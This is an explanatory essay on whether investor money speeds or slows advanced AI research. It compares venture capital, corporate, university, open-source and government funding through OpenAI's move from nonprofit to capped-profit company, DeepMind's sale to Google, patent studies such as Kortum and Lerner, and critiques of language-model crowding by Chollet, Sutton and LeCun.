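# Does Investor Funding Speed or Slow the Development of Advanced AI? Companies, Universities, Open Source and Government Compared

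## How AI research is paid for, and what "faster" means

Research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs skilled people, data and a great deal of compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. "Advanced AI" covers both frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could reason across a wide range of subjects much as people do. The four main funding routes are investors, universities, open collaboration and government programmes. Each route has defenders who think it is the fastest, but they disagree about the evidence and often mean different things by "fast".

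### The four routes

Investor funding is money invested for a financial return. It includes venture capital, profits that large companies reinvest, and money from public shareholders. Founders and executives choose the projects, within any limits their investors set. Investors consider the work a success when their stake becomes worth more than they paid for it.

Most university research money comes from public agencies and charitable foundations, and some comes from the university's own income. A scientist usually proposes the project, and a panel of other scientists advises the agency on whether to fund it. This gives the scientist much of the creative control, meaning the right to choose which problem to work on and how. Success means publishing results that other researchers cite and use and, for the scientist, getting a permanent post.

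In open collaboration, volunteers give their time, companies lend paid staff, and sponsors donate money or compute, so no single funder pays for the work. Contributors pick tasks that interest them or their employers, and a small group of maintainers decides what goes into the shared project. The product is open source, which means anyone may read, change and redistribute it. A project succeeds when many people adopt it and some of them improve it.

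Taxpayers pay for a government programme. Ministers or legislators set its goal, and officials pick the teams, which work in a national laboratory or under contract. The programme succeeds if it meets the goal, which may be a scientific result, a weapon or a national industry.

Projects often mix these routes. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found only three AGI projects based in government institutions, but many others that received government money. These included Cyc, a company project in Texas, and Soar, which a University of Michigan professor runs with a spin-off company. The 33 projects that published some of their code were also spread across institutions, with 14 at private companies and 11 at universities. When a project mixes routes, it helps to ask who can stop it, because that person will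 usually decide what counts as success.

### How investors' money works

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies, mainly with other people's money. That money comes from sources such as university endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals, according to New York University's Entrepreneurial Institute. The legal guide Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) describes the typical American arrangement, in which the outside investors are passive "limited partners" with limited liability, and the firm that manages the fund, the "general partner", makes the decisions.

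Such funds commonly last at least ten years, according to Chambers. The managers make their new investments in the first two to four years, then put more money into the companies that are doing well. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute says managers charge their backers 2% of the fund each year, or $2 million on a $100 million fund, and keep 20% of any profit. It also says that 75% of start-ups fail to return their investors' capital. Managers therefore need a few companies to grow enough to make up for the rest.

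The fund gets its money back by selling its shares in the start-up, either to a larger company that takes the start-up over or on a stock exchange once the start-up has listed. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute warns founders that a fund in its eighth year may want a quick sale, while a younger fund could wait longer.

Venture investors also release their money in stages. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors checked more often on firms with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. They have more reason to check on such firms because a half-finished research idea, unlike a factory, is worth little if the project fails, and because the founders know much better than the investors how the research is going. At each stage, according to Gompers, the investors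 gather information and keep the option to stop funding projects with little chance of reaching the stock market. The sample is more than thirty years old, but an AI start-up whose main asset is its researchers closely resembles the firms that investors checked more often.

A large company that pays for AI out of its own profits can set its own timetable. After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's work did not depend on a fund that had to sell its stake by a fixed date. Google's executives could be patient, but they could also change their minds without consulting any outside backer. The laboratory's security therefore depended on their opinion of it and on how well Google's other businesses did.

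Public shareholders are the third source of investor funding, and they became a very large one in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described Anthropic as the first major AI laboratory to do so, and reported that it raised $81 billion and was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day. Anthropic (2026) gave the final size of the offering as 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy. Six months earlier, it had raised $65 billion privately in its "Series H" (start-ups letter their main funding rounds in order), which was 650 times the size of the $100 million fund in the example above.

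Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares to other investors on any trading day, and the company does not have to pay them back. They influence the company through the share price, their votes and the duties that directors owe them. Many arguments about "investors" are about only one type of investor. For example, a complaint about ten-year funds may be fair when applied to a start-up's early backers but irrelevant to Google or to Anthropic's new shareholders.

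### Three measures of speed

One measure of speed is the date a capability first exists anywhere, even if only its developers know of it. People who worry about rivalry between countries or companies tend to care about this date, as do people who want to know how long society has to prepare.

Progress can also be measured per dollar, by how much capability a given sum buys, regardless of the year. A funder with a fixed budget should care about this measure most. It also matters in the long run, because a wasteful approach can stay ahead only as long as its backers keep paying.

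The last measure is the date when other people can use the capability and build on it. Research is cumulative, and a method kept inside one company for two years does not speed up anyone else's work in that time. Access comes in degrees. A customer who rents a model over the internet can use it but cannot inspect its internals. A model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, allows much more, and one with open training code and data allows more still.

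An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a company and a group of universities both try to build a model that can plan the manufacture of new medicines. The company spends $900 million and has a working model in March 2028, but keeps it for its own use until it starts selling access in June 2029. The universities spend $60 million, succeed in January 2029, and publish everything that month. The company was ten months faster by date of first appearance, but the universities reached the same capability for a fifteenth of the money, and outsiders could build on their work five months before they could buy access to the company's model.

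In this example, as in real cases, some of one side's speed may be due to the other. The universities may have tried harder, or raised their $60 million more easily, because they had heard that the company's model worked. Equally, the company may have started from a method the universities published in 2025.

### Who builds notable models now

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models (91.6%) that the *AI Index Report 2026* lists for 2025. The report is an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Five of the other models came from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other sources and one from academia alone. OpenAI led with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Google and Alibaba are publicly traded companies with large profits from other businesses, so the 91.6% reflects investor funding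 in the broad sense, and we can infer little from it about venture capital.

The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Stanford HAI cautions that it is a manual selection, not a census. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model counts as notable if it improved on the state of the art, was highly cited, was historically significant, had over a million monthly users, or cost over a million dollars to train. A company can pass the last test just by spending, and the test on users also favours organisations that sell products. Epoch AI assigns each model to a sector by its authors' employers and counts it as a collaboration only when at least 30% of the authors come from each side, so one professor among ten authors would not be enough.

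Academia has a much larger share when papers are counted instead of models. It produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 11.5% for industry and 12.4% for government institutions. Industry's number among the 100 most-cited publications of each year fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while its share of notable models was still rising. Companies may simply be publishing less of what they find, so the drop doesn't show that they had run out of ideas. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. The count of models is probably the better guide to when an advance first appears. The count of papers is a closer guide to when others can build on a result, though a paper without a working model is sometimes hard to build on.

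Universities were more prominent in earlier surveys of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, most of them academic or corporate. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72. Using new search tools, including the start-up database Crunchbase, they also found projects that the first survey had missed, which raised the 2017 total to 70. They then sorted the original 2017 list, the expanded 2017 list and the 2020 list by type of institution, using the same rules for each. A few projects belong to two types, so the columns add up to slightly more than the number of projects.

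| Type of institution | 2017, original list (45 projects) | 2017, updated list (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Listed company | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The second and third columns show the change over time, with private companies rising from 32 to 39 and academic projects falling from 21 to 15. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders who left, often for other work on AI, or in one case retired. The count of private companies more than triples over the three years from the first column to the last, but most of that rise comes from the better search.

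These surveys are also a poor baseline for the 2025 figures. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much deep learning work to survey project by project. They also gave every project one entry, although the largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Only DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build frontier models, but this is weak evidence for investor funding because the brain projects differed from DeepMind in their idea and purpose as well as in who paid. They were trying to simulate a brain, with government money meant to advance medicine.

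### Why shares do not settle the question

Whether investors speed AI up depends on what would have happened if the money had come from another source or not at all. Counting who built which models cannot show this. Investors look for people and methods that already show promise, so their companies would do better than average even if the money made no difference. Also, when researchers move from universities into industry, their work counts toward the new employer's total.

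Economists have met the same problem in studying venture capital generally. In *Venture Capital and Innovation* (2011), Hirukawa and Ueda used data on American manufacturing industries up to 2001 to test whether productivity growth helped predict later venture investment, and whether venture investment helped predict later productivity growth. They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour, capital, energy and materials used to produce it. Productivity growth often came before a rise in venture investment. They found little evidence for the reverse order. First-round investment was associated with faster growth two years later, but venture investment was also associated with slower growth after one year. When they used patents instead of productivity, they found no support for either order.

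This is decent evidence that investors follow success, at least in manufacturing, but weaker evidence that their money has no effect. Investors try to foresee booms, and the order of events cannot separate a boom they predicted from one they caused. Results also depend on what is measured. Ueda and Hirukawa's earlier paper, *Venture Capital and Industrial "Innovation"*, confirmed that venture investment had a positive effect on the number of patents in an industry, but found no such effect on total factor productivity. Results vary by country too. A review on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, cites one study across several countries and one of Taiwan that both found a gain in productivity, and calls the American evidence weak.

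Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, tried to separate the effect of venture capital funds from the quality of the firms they choose. In American census data, about 22% of venture-backed firms became high-growth firms, against less than 1% of all firms. Ando built a model of the economy in which founders know their firm's potential and choose between venture capital, banks and "angels", wealthy people who invest directly and mostly give less advice. In the model, only the 0.2% of new firms with the highest potential choose venture capital. Ando then simulated those same firms with other kinds of finance. At age ten, the venture capitalists' advice had made them 22% larger than they would have been with angel money, while bank loans would have left them 52% smaller than angel money.

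Together, those two results mean that a venture-backed firm ends up about two and a half times as large as it would be with a bank loan, but only about a fifth larger than it would be with an angel investor. The estimated benefit of venture capital therefore depends heavily on the alternative. Ando's figures rest on a model and measure firm size, which is very different from scientific progress. They also don't compare venture capital with university grants, open projects or government laboratories. Those are the comparisons that matter for AI, and nobody can rerun the last fifteen years with different funders to test them directly.

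## The case that investor money speeds AI development

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the closest available substitute for an experiment on the effect of investor funding, because it began as a charity and took investors' money a little over three years later. Its founders explained the change at the time, in public and in private emails, by arguing that frontier research costs more than donors will give. They also argued that this research advances through a few very large experiments, so a laboratory must concentrate its people and machines. Once OpenAI had products to sell, its executives added that paying customers can finance the next model.

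### A charity with $130 million

OpenAI made the opposite argument when it opened as a nonprofit in December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wrote that, without financial obligations, they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They encouraged staff to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Funders including Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

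OpenAI received far less than the announced $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) reports less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $130 million in all. But the $1 billion figure was partly meant to impress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the founders, had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". Musk also withheld money in late 2017 during a dispute over control, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence of how much donors would have given if OpenAI had called in every pledge.

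### Why the founders wanted investors

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk in an email that "we lack key ideas" and that massive computing clusters "play a less important role". OpenAI (2024) published the email while Musk was suing it. By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind and attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

Until about 2017, researchers could not easily spread one training run over many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. A rich company could run more experiments at once than a university, but each one took just as long. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single run, and could finish an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor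 of 10 to 100. He also thought that breakthroughs came from models that take seven to ten days to train, because researchers cannot keep a problem in their heads for much longer. If he was right, a laboratory with few chips could not make up for the shortage by training its models for longer.

In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 GPUs and Sutskever wanted 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. The added GPUs would cost OpenAI at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which its donors could have covered. The case for investors rested on later years, when Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially. He thought OpenAI could build AGI by spending less than $10 billion on hardware.

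Some of his other forecasts were badly wrong, including one that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. He also conceded that OpenAI still lacked several key ideas. OpenAI chose which emails to release, in a dispute where it wanted to show that Musk had favoured a for-profit company. Still, the emails record what the founders believed before they had investors to please.

Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk is probably the best evidence on donors. He reported that the possible backers he had spoken to had "appetite for donations" but "very large appetite for investments". This is close to a direct comparison of the two ways of raising money, because he was describing the same people, although he gave no sums. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. He also saw investor funding as an intermediate stage. His July 2017 outline went from a nonprofit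 to a company in 2018 and then to a government project, with question marks for the date.

OpenAI's other founders refused to give Musk the control he wanted, and he left in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

### Investors with a ceiling on their returns

OpenAI (2019) announced its new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. The first investors, among them Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Employees could share in the returns too, which mattered for recruitment. Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI lost people almost only over pay.

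In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, more than seven times what all its donors had given. That October, Altman said OpenAI would need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian 2019). Vanian compared this with the United Way, an American charity that raises $4.6 billion a year. Donors can therefore give billions, but the United Way collects its money from a vast number of people for local causes, while OpenAI wanted to spend comparable sums on computers.

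OpenAI's side has attributed the change to cost. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the speaker said it would be preferable, in a sense, for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until it had finished its mission, but pointed to the price of data centres. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, a podcast interview with a specialist in nonprofit law, Wiblin and Chan Loui (2024) worried that investors would overwhelm the charity, but agreed that OpenAI would have become irrelevant on donations alone. Chan Loui also quoted the company's agreement with its backers, which advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors who accepted those terms were unusually patient, and a typical venture fund might have behaved differently.

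### The bet on language models

OpenAI's GPT models are language models, which learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The first came out in June 2018 with 117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion. Both came out before OpenAI created its for-profit company, so donors paid for the start of the work that made OpenAI famous.

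In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers reported that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell along a smooth curve as they added compute. When they chose the model's size well, the loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. Before paying for a larger training run, a funder could now predict fairly well how much it would lower the loss, though not which new abilities would appear.

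OpenAI acted on this with GPT-3, described in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could often do a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. In January 2018 Brockman's "credible path" had been self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then moved people and compute towards language, and by 2021 it had closed its robotics team. Its early investors had therefore backed a group that could change direction quickly, which mattered more than the group's original plan.

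Despite the founders' argument, a nonprofit might have managed to build GPT-3 without investors, though it would have struggled. Outside estimates put the cost of the final training run at about $5 million to $12 million, less than a tenth of what donors had given, but salaries, earlier experiments and the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI cost much more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost more than $100 million to train, according to Altman, which would have used up most of the donations from OpenAI's first years. For a laboratory with no government or parent company behind it, investors' money was probably a great help in 2020 and close to indispensable by 2023.

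### Why richer laboratories did not go first

Google had far more money and compute than OpenAI, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design the GPT models use. A lack of money cannot explain why Google did not build GPT-3.

David Luan was about the thirtieth person OpenAI hired and later co-led Google Brain, according to Chartable's notes to a podcast interview with him, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He blamed that failure on the way Google shared out compute, through an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace", according to Summify's summary of the interview. In such a market, anyone who wants a large part of the machines for one project must persuade many colleagues to go without. Sutskever had noticed a similar problem in 2017, when he heard that Google Brain's jobs were using up the quotas at DeepMind, which Google also owned. He believed that DeepMind gave each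 researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work. Both men had reasons to flatter OpenAI, but they had also worked at Google.

The laboratories also disagreed about whether making models larger would work. Google's funding let DeepMind try many approaches in turn without relying on any one of them. OpenAI could not try as many, so it had more reason to take the risk of concentrating on one. Google's managers also had a very profitable search business to protect from a chatbot that might replace searches. This is a better explanation for a slow product release than for slow research.

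Even without OpenAI, other companies would probably have built large language models before long. Google published one with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020. OpenAI may have brought the next jump forward by a year or two, but that is a guess. Google and Microsoft also depend on investor funding in the broad sense, so the episode is better evidence about company size than about whether investors do better than other funders. It suggests that a small company can focus more sharply than a large one.

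### Customers and the later rounds

In March 2019 OpenAI had no commercial products and hoped to build safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. But it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued that compute leads to better models, which bring in customers, whose payments help to buy more compute. She wrote that the company's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, while its annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. By October 2026 revenue was close to $70 billion, according to *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026). That figure is presumably also annualised.

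Compute and revenue could rise together for other reasons, such as investors paying for both the computers and the search for customers. OpenAI also still needs investors, even with sales on this scale. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and raised more than $100 billion in early 2026, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's nonprofit has gained from this investment as well. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's shares after the October 2025 restructuring at about $130 billion, a thousand times what donors had given.

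Raising money became harder in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Dina, to fund it until a stock market listing. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI extended the round at the start of December, by which time the target was $20 billion. These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that investors offered less than OpenAI first wanted, and at a lower valuation. Investors could now also compare OpenAI with Anthropic, whose accounts had just become public.

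Even so, the $20 billion target is more than four times what the United Way raises in a year. It is also twice Sutskever's 2017 upper estimate of what all the hardware for AGI would cost. That estimate was much too low, which strengthens his argument that donors could not have paid for it.

### DeepMind and the limits of venture capital

DeepMind's founders raised venture money but later decided it was a poor way to fund their work. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build AGI, with no product in mind. Few investors would back such a plan. That summer, Hassabis and Legg went to a conference in California hoping to meet Peter Thiel. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to him about chess instead of the company, which earned him an invitation to pitch. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested. Later backers included Elon Musk, the Skype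 engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Horizons Ventures, the fund of Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, gives the price as $550 million, while press reports at the time ranged from about $400 million to $650 million. Hassabis has said he sold because fundraising took time away from research and because of the computers Google could offer. His investors still backed him, but he had to keep persuading them, and the sums they supplied were small compared with Google's resources.

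Sutskever's emails suggest how much computing power DeepMind gained from the sale. He believed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. More than a year after that match, OpenAI had 600 GPUs for all its work. DeepMind also kept losing money on a scale that few venture funds could have covered. In 2019 it lost £477 million, about $600 million, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debts. *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) reports that SoftBank's $93 billion fund of 2017 was 30 times larger than any earlier venture fund. The largest fund available to DeepMind in its early years was therefore at most about $3 billion, and a loss like that of 2019 would have used up a fifth of that amount in one year.

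### Does venture capital produce more inventions?

OpenAI and DeepMind both succeeded, and companies that fail seldom have their emails published. For a broader test, defenders of venture capital often turn to Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, who studied patents in twenty American industries from 1965 to 1992. In its simplest form, their model is:

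P = (R + bV)^α × u

P is the number of patents an industry produces in a year, R is its companies' research and development spending, and V is the venture capital invested in it. The exponent α shows how quickly patents rise with spending, and u covers everything else, including how promising the industry's technology is. If b is 1, a venture dollar produces as many patents as a corporate research dollar. The July 2000 version of the paper, quoted by the American innovation-policy group SSTI, estimated that a venture dollar was "about three times more potent" than a corporate one.

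Kortum and Lerner's best-known estimate is that venture capital supplied 8% of industrial innovation between 1983 and 1992. Over that period, venture capital came to slightly less than $3 for every $100 of corporate research. If each venture dollar counts as much as $3 of corporate research, that is equivalent to about $9 of an effective $109, or 8%.

A scientific discovery can bring both investors and patents to an industry, which makes it hard to tell whether venture capital itself increases patenting. Kortum and Lerner dealt with this partly by using a change in pension rules. American pension managers had to invest as a "prudent man" would, and they took this to rule out venture funds. In 1979 the Department of Labor decided that they could put a small share of a diversified portfolio into risky investments, and money began to flow into venture capital. The decision was unrelated to the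 promise of any technology. It should have had the most effect in industries where venture capitalists were already active, so Kortum and Lerner tested whether patenting also rose more in those industries.

They also used corporate research spending as a gauge of opportunity, since companies spend more when a technology looks promising. They then tested whether industries with more venture capital per research dollar also had more patents per research dollar. Venture capital still had a positive effect under both approaches. This is good evidence by the standards of the subject, but the pension test would overstate venture capital's effect if computing and biotechnology, where venture capitalists were already active, took off in the 1980s for scientific reasons.

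Later research on individual firms supports the same conclusion. Lerner and Nanda describe work by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, who found that companies did better after new airline routes made it easier for their venture capital investors to visit. The investors had chosen these companies before the routes opened, so the improvement is less likely to be explained by investors picking better companies.

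The main objection is that patents are a poor measure of progress in AI. Researchers publish some of the most important methods and companies keep others secret, as OpenAI did with the details of GPT-4's training. A start-up may also file patents to impress its next investor, which would make venture capital look more productive than it is.

Kortum and Lerner anticipated the last point. They compared 530 firms in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, and found that other inventors cited the patents of venture-backed firms more often. Howell and colleagues, whom Lerner and Nanda cite, studied American patents from 1976 to 2017 and found that venture-backed firms were two to four times as likely as others to have filed the most influential ones. So start-ups were not simply filing more patents of little value. Defenders can add that patents understate what AI companies discover, because the companies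 keep some discoveries secret. But Ueda and Hirukawa found no productivity gain, even though the effect on patents grew stronger in the late 1990s.

The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI. Kortum and Lerner measured venture capital when it was small compared with corporate research, and the first few million dollars for a neglected idea may achieve far more per dollar than the next $20 billion for OpenAI. They also compared venture capital only with companies' own research budgets, so their study, like Ando's, leaves out universities and governments.

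## The case that investor money slows AI development

Several leading AI researchers think the rush of money into companies like OpenAI has slowed the field, though only some of their complaints are about investors. They argue that laboratories have concentrated too heavily on language models, that other ideas have lacked staff and funding, and that competition has led companies to withhold findings they would once have published. Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company in the late 1990s, adds that a business has to look for products long before this kind of research is ready.

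### Who blames investors, and for what

In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said this was because OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing frontier research, and because excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" for everything else. Chollet thought progress had been faster in 2015 or 2016, when about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they were exploring more directions.

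Chollet's estimate depends on his view that language models are the wrong path. He said that laboratories had still shared everything four years earlier. Even if all research had stopped then, the field would have been only four years behind when he spoke. His larger figure must therefore include years that he expected the field to lose later by continuing with language models.

Investors are connected to Chollet's estimate indirectly, though he did not mention them when he gave it. They paid for OpenAI's growth, and a company that hopes to earn them a return has a reason to keep its methods from competitors. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4.

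Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions". He speculated that this happens because researchers who start by building human knowledge into their systems become psychologically attached to that approach, and then people with more scalable methods overtake them.

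Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, comes closest to blaming money. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into an industry counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he argued at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that laboratories hire each other's engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something different.

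LeCun's favourite laboratories were corporate. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he praised Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, and described trying to recreate its freedom at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. He also said that grant programmes steer university researchers. He seems to object more to close control of researchers than to investors' money. But companies can tighten that control when their plans change. LeCun left Meta after 12 years, as it was turning towards more powerful language models under a new AI chief, according to Fortune (2025).

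LeCun agrees with Chollet about secrecy. He has seen ideas move up through management at industrial laboratories without anyone checking them. He thinks a laboratory that stops publishing slows itself down because outsiders can no longer find its mistakes.

All three men have since started companies, and LeCun's has raised over $1 billion, so investors fund some alternatives to language models. The three would now benefit if investors lost confidence in their rivals, although each held his view before he started his company.

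### Three objections to language models

Chollet thinks of a language model as a huge memory, filled during training with patterns and small programs. Given a familiar kind of problem, it retrieves a suitable program and puts in the new values. He defines intelligence as the ability to assemble a new program for a problem unlike any seen before. A larger model has more programs to retrieve, so it is more useful, but in his view it is no more intelligent.

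Chollet's example was a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He told Patel that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed with unusual shifts such as nine. A system that had worked out the general method could handle any shift. Chollet wanted to build systems that search through possible programs, with a neural network suggesting which to try first.

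Sutton objects that language models learn what a person would say, when they should be learning what will happen if they act. Their parameters also stay fixed once training ends, so they do not keep learning from their work as an animal or an employee would. He therefore disagrees with many people who quote his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, in favour of bigger models. *The Bitter Lesson* observed that methods that could exploit growing compute had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of this lesson. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they depend on human writing, which is finite.

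LeCun points out that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. He therefore wants systems that discard the details they cannot predict and predict the rest in a simplified, abstract form. Given the present state of the world and a possible action, such a "world model" would predict the state that follows, so a machine could compare several actions before choosing one.

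These researchers agree that the field is too narrow, but each would replace language models with something different. An investor who believed all three would still have to guess which idea to fund, or fund several.

### Does crowding slow research?

Crowding into one approach might lower the chance that any laboratory develops AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories can each test one approach, and that each approach independently has a 20% chance of working. If all ten choose the same approach, the chance that any of them succeeds is 20%, but if they choose ten different ones, it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Each investor may still prefer the popular approach, because it is easier to judge, to hire for and to sell to the next investor.

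The calculation assumes that one laboratory can afford to test an approach properly, but Sutskever's emails suggest that this is often false. If a fair test takes the compute of all ten laboratories, splitting the money among them produces ten inconclusive experiments. Trying many approaches helps the field when tests are cheap, but tests of language models became very expensive, so concentrating the money helps more.

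Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, examined whether the field was becoming less varied. They used software to sort AI papers from a large online archive into topics by the words in their abstracts. They measured diversity in several ways, accounting for the number of topics, how evenly the papers were spread among them and how much the topics differed. A field with most of its papers on two closely related topics would score low.

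"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of AI research topics had stopped growing in the years before the study, even though researchers were publishing many more papers. Research involving companies was less diverse than university research and was cited more often. Companies concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on other methods, on health and on the social effects of AI. Research at some of the most prestigious universities was also less diverse than their size would suggest.

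This is good evidence that companies' research was narrower, but weaker evidence that their money narrowed the field. The result for leading universities could reflect their ties with companies, or it could mean that academics follow fashions too. The study also came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure the effect of the investment that followed. And a field may narrow because its researchers have found something that works, in which case narrowing would accompany faster progress.

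Lerner and Nanda, who are broadly sympathetic to venture capital, argue that it might neglect good ideas because it suits only a narrow range of innovations, mainly those that a company can test quickly and cheaply and whose market soon becomes clear. Software fits much better than new materials or clean energy. They also worry that a small number of firms control much of the money. About 50 firms raised half of the venture capital in the five years to 2018, so the tastes of a few hundred people can decide which technologies get funded.

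In 2018, language models were expensive and had no customers, so they did not obviously fit this pattern. They fit it much better after OpenAI published its scaling curve in 2020. Program search and world models had no comparable curve, so investors could have had sensible reasons to crowd into language models even if another approach had more potential.

### An AI company that ran out of money

Webmind Inc. did get investor funding for an unusual approach. Goertzel, a former academic who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science, started the company in 1997 to build a program with human-level intelligence. He thought of a mind as a huge population of small programs, or "agents", that recognise patterns in each other. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, his essay on the company's collapse, Goertzel (2001) recalled that the first real money came in early 1998 from a co-founder's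 family and would last only a few months. He planned to support the research by using parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets from the news.

Wealthy readers of a Wall Street Journal article invested in Webmind, and a small Chicago venture capital firm followed in early 1999. Few of these investors understood the software, according to Goertzel. One partner at the firm told potential backers that they would have a good story for cocktail parties whether the company succeeded or failed. The venture capitalists wanted to invest more than Webmind would accept; Goertzel and his colleagues turned down the extra money because they expected revenue soon.

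At its peak Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. In *Digital Intuition*, his technical account of the project, Goertzel says about 45 people worked on the core AI by March 2001. That is about a third of the peak staff, though the company had probably begun layoffs by then. The others worked on market prediction, sorting documents into categories, other products, sales and operations.

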